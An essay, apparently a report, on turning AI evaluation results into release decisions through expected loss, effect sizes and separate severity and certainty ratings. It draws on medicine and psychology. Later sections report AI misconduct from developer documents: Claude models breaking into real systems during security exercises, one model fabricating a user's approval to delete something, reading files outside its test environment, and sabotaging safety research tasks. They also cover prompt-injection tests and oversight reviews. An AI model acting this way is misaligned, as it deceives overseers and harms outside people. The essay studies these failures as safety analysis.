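Claxton and colleagues still use uncertainty, but to decide whether to collect more data. A developer that knew for certain whether its model was flawed would never make the wrong decision, so the most it should pay for that knowledge is the expected loss it faces now, the smaller of $pL$ and $(1-p)C$. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information.

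Real tests make errors, so they are worth less than a perfect test. Suppose wrongly holding the model costs \$1 million, wrongly releasing it costs \$99 million, and a further test would catch 90% of serious flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound models.

| Probability of a flaw before the test | Best action without the test | Value of perfect information | Value of this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Release | \$9,900 | \$0 |
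| 0.5% | Release | \$495,000 | \$396,000 |
| 2% | Hold | \$980,000 | \$733,000 |
| 50% | Hold | \$500,000 | \$0 |

At 2%, the developer would hold the model without the test and expect to lose \$980,000. With the test, it would release the model after a clean result and lose an average of \$198,000 from missed flaws and \$49,000 from false alarms. The test therefore saves \$733,000 on average, and the developer should run it if it costs less than that, including the cost of the delay.

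In the top and bottom rows, the test is worth nothing because no result would change the decision. If the probability of a flaw starts at 50%, a clean result lowers it only to about 10%, still far above the 1% at which the developer would release the model. A better test could be worth paying for. The same calculation also shows when to stop testing, which significance tests and margins do not.

Claxton and colleagues also calculated which uncertainties were most worth reducing. Perfect information about every part of the donepezil decision would have been worth up to \$339 million. Most of this came from not knowing how long the drug keeps working, worth \$270 million by itself, because the trial had lasted only 24 weeks and the researchers had to rely on the guesses of 13 clinicians. Better figures on patients' quality of life would have been worth \$36 million. (The values for separate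 inputs do not add up to the total, because the inputs interact.)

An AI developer could use this method to decide whether to get more prompts, better graders or data on how people use the model. More prompts are probably the easiest to get but often not the most useful, because they do not fix graders' mistakes or make the test more like real use. Manski calls such errors identification problems and thinks they are often larger than sampling error.

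### Effect size × exposure × severity

To estimate $L$ for a small rise in failures, one can multiply three numbers:

$$\text{expected extra harm} = \Delta \times N \times s$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rise in the rate of harmful replies, $N$ is the number of conversations in which the failure could occur, and $s$ is the average harm from one such reply. In the million-prompt comparison, the rate of harmful replies rose by 0.02 percentage points. Over a billion conversations like the test prompts, that is 200,000 more harmful replies (95% interval: 110,000 to 290,000).

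If harm is proportional to the number of harmful replies, the expected harm depends only on the average of the plausible rises. The width of the interval then doesn't affect which model to choose, though it does affect whether to test further. The formula also counts larger rises as proportionally worse, which a margin does not.

The estimate depends heavily on how many real conversations resemble the test prompts. If only one in 1,000 does, $N$ is a million and the rise means 200 extra harmful replies instead of 200,000. Severity can vary just as much. If one in 1,000 of the 200,000 extra replies led to a serious injury, there would be 200 injuries, but if one in a million did, there would probably be none.

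### Suicidal planning among ChatGPT users

Real figures on exposure are rare. Some of the best are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Çelebi (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that the first figure comes to over a million people a week, since ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users.

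That number measures how common a condition is among users. It does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or gave anyone a bad reply. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and some of them may get useful help. To estimate the harm the model causes, one would also need to know how often it replies badly in these conversations, and how much worse people fare after a bad reply than they would have with a good one or with no chatbot.

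OpenAI published part of the first of these. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. We therefore can't multiply 1.2 million people by the remaining 9% to estimate that there are 108,000 bad replies a week.

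For ordinary use, OpenAI gave only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies that did not fully meet its standards. If each of the 1.2 million people had one relevant conversation a week, the improvement would prevent 78,000 such replies a week if the old rate was 10%, but only 780 if it was 0.1%. OpenAI did not publish the old rate, so readers cannot tell which estimate is closer.

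The 0.15% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI writes that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the estimate considerably, and that its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Suppose the true share were 0.05% and the system caught all of those users but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. The estimate would then be 0.15%, and two thirds of the people flagged would not be at risk. Expert clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so the measured rate of bad replies also depends partly on who grades them.

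### Psychology's dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued about whether small effects become important when they occur many times. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that they do, using an example from baseball. The correlation between a player's batting skill and the result of a single turn at bat is only about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But a typical major-league player bats about 550 times in a season. A player who gets a hit 30% of the time therefore makes 55 more hits in a season than one who gets a hit 20% of the time, and their salaries differ by millions of dollars.

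They also cite a correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack, which amounted to 85 fewer heart attacks among 10,845 people. Similarly, a slightly more persuasive advertisement could matter if 30 million people saw it. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) went further and called small effects the "indispensable foundation" of a cumulative psychology.

Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) replied in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that researchers who say an effect accumulates need evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument. Götz and colleagues had cited work on the Implicit Association Test, which measures automatic associations with social groups. According to Primbs and colleagues, researchers have not shown that the small effects found with that test accumulate, or explained how they would.

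They also criticize the aspirin example by comparing aspirin to bulletproof vests. Vests have a tiny effect on deaths in the whole population, because hardly anyone gets shot, but a large effect among people who do. Aspirin's average effect is small for the same reason. But most psychology studies recruit people whom the treatment is supposed to help, so a small average effect in those studies may mean that the treatment does little.

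An average change in an AI evaluation can come from a large change in a few conversations or a small change in many. In a sample of ordinary conversations, a rise of 0.02 points could mean a rise of 20 points in one conversation in 1,000 and no change in the rest, which would be alarming. In a test made up entirely of dangerous requests, the same average could mean that the model became slightly worse at handling all of them. Evaluators can tell which happened by breaking the results down by type of conversation.

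The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Funder and Ozer accept that some effects level off or reverse with repetition, and Primbs and colleagues accept that an effect can be small for each person and still save many lives. They disagree mostly about who has to argue whether a small effect matters. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues found that 31 of the first 48 articles citing Götz and colleagues did so to justify an effect's importance. They found no discussion in any of the 48 of why the observed effect might not matter. The critics seem right on this point, since multiplying any effect by a large number makes it look important.

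### Which effects add up for a widely used model

Anvari and colleagues list mechanisms that can make an effect larger outside a study and others that can cancel it. For a chatbot, the easiest mechanism to argue for is that effects add up over many people, because one model answers all of its users. If a model states a wrong drug dose slightly more often, each wrong answer can do harm on its own, and the total harm grows with the number of people who ask. This argument mainly requires that the error rate in the test also holds in real use.

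Some harms also spread beyond the user. Anvari and colleagues cite an experiment with 61 million Facebook users in which messages about voting changed the behavior of recipients' close friends. Faulty code from a model could spread in a similar way if programmers copy it into software that others use.

When a harm requires someone to complete every step in a chain, partial help to different people does not add up. If a model helps 200,000 users with one step each in making a weapon, and none of them can complete the other steps, no weapon gets made. The risk depends on whether the model makes any one person or group more likely to complete every step, and the total number of dangerous replies is a poor measure of that.

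Repeated effects on the same user are the hardest to predict. One slightly flattering reply may have no effect, but hundreds might gradually change how someone makes decisions. OpenAI says that recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, since the signs can be spread across many messages. Users may instead get used to flattery and ignore it, start to distrust the model, or return to their usual mood after each conversation. Evaluating single replies cannot distinguish these possibilities, so researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks or months.

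An effect can also change direction with a different group of people. In the United States, officials offered poorer couples marriage programs based on research with middle-class couples. The programs had positive results at one site, negative results at another and no effect at the other six. A safety measure tested on English-speaking adults could likewise work differently for teenagers or in other languages.

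### Putting a price on severity

Critics of decision theory have long objected that the consequences of a decision are too uncertain to quantify. Claxton and colleagues reply that people who refuse to quantify them still make the same judgments, but privately and perhaps inconsistently. Making the numbers public lets others dispute them.

A developer can often avoid putting an exact price on harm by calculating the price at which its decision would change. Suppose holding back the new model would cost \$10 million in lost benefits and releasing it would cause 200,000 extra harmful replies. Releasing is the worse choice if the average harmful reply does more than \$50 of damage. The average is probably below \$50 if the replies are mostly rude jokes, and probably far above it if some contain usable instructions for suicide. The calculation is least helpful when the replies vary in severity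 and nobody has sorted them.

Health economists have standard units and customary prices, but Claxton and colleagues still repeated their analysis with values from \$1,000 to \$100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year. AI developers have no accepted value for the harm from a bad reply, so they have even more reason to publish results for a range of values.

### Tiny probabilities of catastrophe

Weighing expected harm works badly when the worst outcome is enormous and its probability is unknown. If a disaster would kill 10 million people, a model that raises its probability by one in 10 million adds one expected death, while a model that raises it by one in 10,000 adds 1,000. No existing evaluation can distinguish between those two increases, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess.

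The rule for holding a model back has the same problem. If $L$ is a million times $C$, the developer should hold the model back unless the probability of a serious flaw is below about one in a million. No test could make anyone that confident, because the chance of a mistake in the test itself is higher, so the rule would forbid every release. Someone could also argue that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a pandemic, and the same arithmetic would require releasing it.

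Claxton and colleagues suggest including any special concern about rare catastrophes in the measure of benefit. This changes how much weight a catastrophe gets, but its probability is still unknown. Minimax regret doesn't need the probability, but the worst outcome anyone lists then determines the answer. For rare catastrophes, a developer is better off setting limits on specific capabilities than relying on expected loss. Expected loss is more useful for frequent, moderate harms, where evaluators can measure the rates.

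### Who bears the harm

The total expected harm does not show who is harmed. Manski notes that economists often use utilitarian measures, which add up everyone's welfare, but sometimes also include principles of fairness. If each harmful reply does the same damage, a plain sum counts 200,000 of them the same whether they are spread across all users or go mostly to suicidal teenagers.

Small benefits to many people can also outweigh severe harm to a few. If a model saves each of 100 million people ten minutes, the total is about 1,900 years, roughly what 48 people would lose by dying 40 years early. Few people would accept that trade just because the totals match. A developer could give more weight to severe harms or to vulnerable groups, as Claxton and colleagues propose for concerns about equity. A more transparent option is to report expected harm separately for each group and limit how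 much any group may bear, although this brings back a cut-off.

### Errors multiplied by a billion

Multiplying by exposure also multiplies any error in the measurement. Funder and Ozer warn that small effects are more likely than large ones to come entirely from a flaw in the study. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 takes about 1,500 people, and even then something as subtle as the experimenter's expectations might have produced it. Primbs and colleagues add that in large enough psychological data sets nearly everything correlates with everything else, and that some researchers put these background correlations as high as 0.10. *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs*, a published reply to Funder and Ozer, also raises doubts about whether a small effect extends beyond the conditions of the study that found it, and whether that study measured what it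 was meant to.

All of these doubts apply to the 200,000 extra harmful replies. As an earlier example showed, a rise of 0.02 points could appear without any extra harmful replies if the grader wrongly flagged slightly more of the new model's harmless ones. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that this happened, the expected number falls to 100,000, which may still be too many to ignore.

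People could check whether false alarms explain the rise by reading the replies that the grader flagged, whereas testing another million prompts with the same grader would not help. The grader flagged only 2,200 replies, 1,000 from the old model and 1,200 from the new one, so at five minutes each, reading them would take about 180 hours. This would not reveal harmful replies that the grader missed.

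## Rating certainty and severity separately

If a developer halves its estimate of extra harmful replies because it doubts its grader, the new number may be a sensible basis for a decision, but a reader who sees only that number can't tell it from a well-measured rise half as large. The distinction matters because someone should check the grader in the first case and fix the model in the second. One way to keep the cases distinct is to publish separate ratings for how bad the failure would be if it is real and how strong the evidence is, and never merge them.

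### How medicine does it

Many groups that write medical guidelines use a system called GRADE, which an international working group began developing in 2000. For each outcome, such as deaths or strokes, they rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means they are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low certainty means the true effect is probably quite different from the estimate. They report the size of the effect separately, and they also rate how much each outcome matters to patients on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means "critical". They can therefore have high certainty that a drug has only a small effect on a critical outcome.

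Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high certainty rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Raters can then lower the rating for five reasons, each of which has a counterpart in AI testing.

| Reason to lower certainty | Example in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias (flaws in how researchers ran the study) | The grader wrongly flags more of one model's harmless replies |
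| Inconsistency (studies disagree) | The new model looks worse on one benchmark and better on another |
| Indirectness (the study's patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question) | The test prompts do not resemble what users type |
| Imprecision (the interval is wide) | The 50-prompt comparison, with an interval from −1 to 21 points |
| Publication bias (researchers do not publish some results) | The developer leaves out results that it considers noise |

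Raters can also raise the certainty of observational evidence, most commonly because the effect is large. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 can raise certainty by one level, and a ratio above 5 or below 0.2 by two, because a bias that could produce a ratio of 1.2 can seldom produce one of 5. In the standard example, babies who slept on their fronts had about four times the odds of sudden infant death. Nobody had run a randomized trial, but it was hard to think of another difference between the families that could explain so large a gap.

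The same reasoning works for AI models. A tiny grader error could produce the whole rise in the million-prompt comparison. But to produce a rise from 0.1% to 10%, the grader would have to wrongly flag about one harmless reply in ten, and anyone who read a few dozen of the flagged replies would notice. This argument applies only to the size of an effect. A failure isn't better established because it could kill someone, so severity should never raise the certainty rating.

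### Climate reports and software flaws

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Its likelihood words stand for probabilities: "likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and authors set it by judging how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its 2010 guidance, the panel told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. They can write that an outcome is unlikely and that they have only medium confidence in that judgment. Neither scale measures how much damage the outcome would do, so authors have to describe that separately.

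Multiplying the two ratings together makes an uncertain flaw look less severe, as happened in software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and 7.0 or more counts as high. Earlier versions had an optional metric called "report confidence" for how sure analysts were that the flaw existed. In version 3.1, this metric multiplied the score by 0.92 if the report was unconfirmed. A flaw that would score 7.0 if confirmed dropped to 6.5 and became "medium", although it would do just as much damage if it was real. Version 4.0, released in 2023, removed the metric, so confidence no longer lowers the severity score, but CVSS now has no place to record confidence.

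Readers don't always understand even one scale. In a 24-country experiment published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the climate panel's likelihood words. People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but the gap shrank when the numbers appeared next to the words. There is less direct evidence on whether readers keep likelihood and confidence apart when they see both. US intelligence agencies seem to doubt it, since their 2015 standards forbid analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A safety report with two ratings should therefore label them clearly and define each level, preferably in numbers.

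### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic uses a single scale for alignment risk, the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by taking harmful actions of their own accord. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and in February 2026 Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

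Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August 2026, in its *Risk Report* (2026), and kept it there in the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the card, Anthropic explains that it raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain, even though it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". In April, by contrast, it had kept the label unchanged although it thought the risk had gone up.

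The incidents gave Anthropic good reason to be less certain. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in August in a set the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that its own alignment tests had not caught these cases.

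Uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to raise a single rating. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. New incidents then convince it that there is a 10% chance that its tests are missing something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The average of the two possibilities is

$$0.9 \times 0.01\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 0.109\%$$

or about 11 times the original estimate, even though the developer still thinks the original estimate is probably right. A decision based on expected loss should use the higher figure. But the word "low" doesn't tell readers whether the models got worse or the evidence did.

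Readers of the August report took the change to be about the models. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reflected this reading, although the article mentioned the incidents. A security blog's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), said the risk had moved up "in severity". It also noted that Anthropic had kept its "low" rating for automated research, the risk that models speed up AI development dangerously, but with "noticeably less conviction" because models had outgrown its best tests. If the post is right about that rating, a loss of certainty raised one rating in the report and left another unchanged.

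A single word is also easy to get wrong. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of an earlier system card, which had given alignment risk as "low" when the rating in the body was "very low". With two ratings, the August change might have read, using illustrative levels, "risk: very low, as before; certainty: reduced from moderate to low", and a reader would see at once what had changed.

### METR's reviews

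In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the alignment part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

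In effect, the review gives two ratings, low risk and low certainty. It would sound like an endorsement if someone quoted only the agreement, or like a finding of danger if they quoted only the criticism. The agreement is also based on the model's limited capabilities, which stop being reassuring once the next model is more capable. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

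METR has separated the two questions in other reviews. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This was a criticism of the evidence, and the risk could still have been very low. With much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

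### "Slight regression", "within error bars" and "fewer than 0.01%"

In the September system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 a "slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, and an improvement on Mythos 5. "Slight" describes the size of the change in an average score, but not how sure Anthropic is of the change or whether the additional failures were serious.

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on a test of factual knowledge, a difference reported as "within error bars." That phrase describes only how certain the decline is. Without the size of the error bars, readers can't tell whether the data also fit a large decline.

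Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" while doing tasks for the company's staff. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it made up a quotation from the user giving that approval. Even a rate this low would allow up to 100,000 such cases if Anthropic monitored a billion completions. Most completions also give a model no restriction to work around, so the share of blocked tasks in which the model cheats would be more informative, and it could be much higher. Anthropic's figure also covers only the cases that its automated monitoring caught.

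The card does better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of a model. In tests where models operated a computer, 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 succeeded against Opus 5. Anthropic reports these counts and says the difference can't be distinguished from noise. Readers can use the counts to check this, but the attacks covered only 14 scenarios, so a confidence interval that treated all 2,800 as independent would be too narrow.

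Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate but noted that it omitted a borderline result about sensitive content. Anthropic replied that it had not mentioned the result because it was within noise, so a possible problem was left out because the evidence for it was uncertain. With a separate certainty field, the developer could have listed the result and marked it as weak.

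Anthropic gave a "low severity" rating to the incident in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. It explains that the model changed nothing outside the evaluation, used no hacking techniques such as stolen credentials, did not hide what it did, and did not seem to be looking for weaknesses. The last two reasons are mostly about the model's intentions, which help predict what it might do next but do not make this incident less harmful. Anthropic also notes that the flaw could in theory have let the model run any code. A fuller rating would give both the harm that occurred and the harm that could have occurred.

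### What the automated audit scores measure

Most of the behavioral comparisons in the card come from an automated audit. For each model, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions in which another model tries to provoke bad behavior, based on about 2,100 scenarios. Mythos 5 then scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behavior, with a maximum score of 10. Anthropic publishes the average scores with 95% intervals.

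According to the captions, a lower score means "a lower rate or severity" of the behavior, so the score combines how often a model fails with how badly. A rise of 0.09 in the average could mean that 41 of the 4,100 sessions became 9 points worse, or that 369 became 1 point worse. A developer should be much more worried by the first case.

Averaging also hides rare problems because the judge scores nearly every session on every kind of behavior. A conversation about personal finance counts towards the average for help with biological weapons. If only one session in 50 gave the model a chance to help with a weapon, and scores in those sessions worsened by 5 points, the average would rise by just 0.1. Anthropic writes that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models.

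The intervals cover only sampling error, and they may understate even that because Anthropic ran many of the scenarios twice. If both runs of a scenario always got the same score and the calculation treated them as independent, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. Publishing the share of sessions above a few fixed severity levels, with an interval for each, would solve the merging problem with little extra work, because the judge has already scored every session.

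### Simula's criticism of reassuring headlines

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, makes a related complaint about an earlier Anthropic card. It compares the card with four older ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers write that Anthropic reported safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It was also worse at resisting prompt injection and handling self-harm risks. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider this an industry-wide problem.

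Anthropic's launch announcement does fit the description. It called Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That can be true of the average, but the announcement doesn't mention the regressions. Simula's own summary is incomplete too, since it gives the ratio of seven without the underlying rates.

### A model entry for one failure

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could clearly verify or refute. An entry with separate fields for certainty and severity would be a step toward such claims. The example below is based on a UK AI Security Institute test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network,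 with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The interval in the example uses Wilson's method, and the severity and certainty ratings are our own.

| Field | Entry | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | Retraining the model or giving it clearer limits |
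| 95% interval | 11% to 35%, for repeated runs of this exercise | More runs |
| Severity | At least moderate, because the actions affected outsiders | Finding out what each action did to them |
| Exposure | Security tasks with internet access and without safeguards; members of the public get Fable 5, which has safeguards | Giving more people the version without safeguards |
| Certainty that it happened | High: the institute reported it and Anthropic examined the transcripts | Errors in the transcripts |
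| Certainty that the rate applies to ordinary use | Low: one exercise under unusual conditions | Tests on varied tasks with safeguards on |

The entry needs two certainty ratings because its two claims are not equally well supported. Nobody disputes that the model did these things, but the 21% rate in this exercise is weak evidence of how often a customer's coding assistant would do something similar. GRADE's term for this problem is indirectness, and more runs of the same exercise would not fix it.

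A full entry would also grade the worst of the nine runs separately from the typical one. The entry for the fabricated approval would be very different, with a rate below 0.01%, a large number of uses and a severity that depends on what the model was about to delete. On a single scale, both failures could easily be rated "moderate".

### Do decision-makers need one rating?

Critics of separate ratings can fairly point out that a release is a single decision. An executive who sees "severe, low certainty" next to "mild, high certainty" has to decide which problem to deal with first, and will combine the ratings in their head if nobody does it on paper. A developer with hundreds of findings also needs a way to sort them. A report that only listed the separate ratings would leave the hardest step to the reader.

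Combining the ratings by formula is still a bad solution, because failures that need different responses can get the same score. Suppose a developer multiplies severity, from 0 to 10, by the probability that the failure is real. A failure with severity 10 and a probability of 20% scores 2, and so does a certain failure with severity 2. The developer should probably test the severe failure again and restrict the model in the meantime, because the result could change its decision. It should just fix the mild one, since another test would waste money.

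GRADE is a better example to follow because guideline panels that use it reach a single recommendation. After rating the certainty of the evidence and the importance of each outcome, a panel recommends for or against a treatment, either strongly or weakly. The panel judges this rather than calculating it from the ratings, and has to explain how it weighed benefits, harms and patients' preferences. Low certainty usually leads to a weak recommendation, but GRADE allows exceptions. For example, a panel can recommend strongly against a treatment with modest benefits if low-certainty evidence suggests that it might cause catastrophic harm.

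A developer could do the same by ending each entry with an action, such as "release", "restrict until retested" or "hold", and a one-sentence reason. An executive would then have one recommendation to act on, and outsiders could see whether the developer was worried about the failure or about the evidence. With separate ratings, a developer might use "low certainty" as an excuse to ignore a serious warning, and the exception for catastrophic harm also addresses that danger. A developer that releases the model anyway should say what evidence would raise the certainty and when it will collect it.

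## How medicine and psychology choose a minimum effect

A developer that withholds a model because of a failure should be able to say how small the failure would have to be for it to release the model. That size is the minimum important effect, and critics say it is only a convention. Medical researchers have argued over such thresholds since the 1980s.

*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018), from a British project, gives some of the most thorough advice on how large a difference a trial should be designed to detect. It distinguishes important differences from realistic ones, and recommends that a large trial target a difference that at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients or doctors, considers important. Under the guidance, researchers should justify the target for every outcome except deaths and other serious harms,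 whose importance may be self-evident. In practice, many researchers seem to choose whatever target is convenient or fits the budget.

### Asking patients what they notice

In 1989, Roman Jaeschke and colleagues proposed basing the minimum effect on patients' own reports of change. People with chronic heart or lung disease rated symptoms such as breathlessness and fatigue on seven-point scales at several visits. They also said whether they felt better, worse or the same overall, and how large any change was. Among those who reported a small change, scores had changed by about half a point per question on average, so the researchers took half a point as the minimum important difference. The patient's overall rating became known as an anchor, because it ties an abstract score to something people understand.

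Muir, Hill and colleagues (2024) review thresholds for dementia trials in *Minimal clinically important difference in Alzheimer's disease*. They say an anchor has to be easy to interpret and related to the score. The relation is often weak. In two studies they review, a 4-point threshold on a cognitive test identified only 22% to 55% of the patients who had worsened by other ratings. Some anchors are also circular, because researchers derived the threshold for one dementia scale from changes on another, which needs its own threshold.

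How much change people notice can also depend on how ill they were to begin with. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) allow for this in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*. They used data from 1,122 patients in two depression trials to estimate the change in score at which a patient with a given starting severity has a 50% chance of feeling better.

### Half a standard deviation

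In 2003, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues compared thresholds from 38 studies of quality of life and found that most were close to half a standard deviation. They suggested that this reflects a general limit on how finely people can tell levels of anything apart. As a shortcut, researchers can therefore set the threshold at half the standard deviation of patients' scores at the start of a study. *Incidence and management of diarrhoea associated with abemaciclib and endocrine therapy*, a study of cancer patients, did this because its questionnaire had no established threshold, and got a threshold of 5.53 points.

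The shortcut is weak because a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, which need not be related to how much a change matters to any of them. The shortcut also sets the threshold far too high for rare failures. If a model gives harmful replies 1% of the time, the standard deviation across replies is about 10 percentage points. Half of that is about 5 points, so the rate could rise to almost 6% before the rise counted as important.

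Cook and colleagues advise against thresholds based only on the spread of a scale's scores or its measurement error. Muir and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also prefers thresholds based on anchors.

### Expert panels, costs and the FDA's two steps

Researchers can also ask experts, through a panel, a survey or interviews, how large a difference would change what they do. Cook and colleagues favor this method along with anchors. But experts can disagree widely. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test used in dementia, a survey of clinicians put the smallest important decline at 3.72 points, while an expert meeting put it at 1 to 2. The meeting considered only moderate and severe dementia, which may partly explain the gap. Muir and colleagues rated the study that used the meeting as having a high risk of bias because it did not record the number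 of experts, their fields or how they reached their answer.

Cost–benefit analysis gives the smallest effect that is worth paying for. Suppose a treatment costs \$2,000 more per patient and prevents a complication that would take away two quality-adjusted life-years. If we value each of those years at \$50,000, preventing one complication is worth \$100,000, so the treatment has to prevent at least 2 complications per 100 patients. If we value each year at \$100,000, it only has to prevent 1. The calculation is easy to check, but people who disagree about the value of a year of health will still disagree about the minimum effect.

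The FDA recommends two steps for setting the margin in a non-inferiority test of a new drug against an older one. First, the company uses earlier trials of the older drug against a placebo to make a cautious estimate of the older drug's effect, usually the weaker end of the 95% interval. If the older drug prevented 3 strokes per 100 patients, with an interval from 2 to 4, the cautious estimate is 2. Doctors then judge how much of this effect it would be acceptable to lose. A common choice is half, which gives a margin of 1 extra stroke per 100 patients.

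The cautious estimate is justified because a new drug that keeps some of the older drug's effect is probably still better than a placebo, which the new trial can't test directly without a placebo group. This reasoning assumes that the older drug works as well now as it did in the earlier trials. Requiring the new drug to keep half of the effect is closer to a convention.

### Antidepressants and the 3-point criterion

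For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008), Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues used a freedom of information request to get data that drug companies had submitted to the FDA, including unpublished trials. Their main analysis covered 35 trials of four antidepressants, with 5,133 patients. The trials measured depression on the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 52. On average, patients improved by 9.60 points on a drug and 7.80 on a placebo.

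The difference of 1.80 points was clearly statistically significant. But Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the National Health Service, had used either 3 points or half a standard deviation as its criterion for a clinically significant difference. The drugs met the half-standard-deviation criterion only for patients who started with scores above 28, at the upper end of very severe depression.

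Later analyses hardly changed the estimate. *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety* (Kirsch, 2019) reports that they found differences between 1.62 and 2.56 points. One of them, led by an FDA official, covered 73,178 patients and again found a difference of 1.8 points. The dispute is therefore mostly about the threshold.

Kirsch concedes that NICE's criterion is arbitrary, but replies that the 0.05 limit for p-values is too. He and Joanna Moncrieff proposed basing the threshold on clinicians' judgments instead. In an earlier analysis of trial data, clinicians had rated each patient's overall improvement. Patients rated "minimally improved" had typically dropped 7 points on the Hamilton scale, and those who had dropped 3 points were typically rated unchanged. Antidepressants fall further short of this standard than of NICE's. *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants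 assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale*, a 2020 meta-analysis, gives a threshold of about 4 points based on patients' own ratings. Its estimate of the drugs' effect, 2.07 points (95% interval 1.76 to 2.37), is below all three thresholds.

In *One (effect) size does not fit at all*, Hieronymus, Jauhar and colleagues (2020) reply that the 7-point threshold has no scientific basis. The researchers who first linked the two ratings had described minimal improvement as a drop of 25% to 35% from the starting score, not a fixed number of points. A 7-point drop is 25% for a patient who starts at 28, and most trial patients start well below that.

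They also show that the threshold is almost impossible to meet. Most placebo groups finish a trial with an average below 14 points, so a drug that beat placebo by 7 would need an average below 7. Doctors usually count a patient with 7 points or fewer as in remission, and healthy volunteers score about 3. The drug would therefore meet the threshold for a "minimal" benefit only if nearly every patient recovered.

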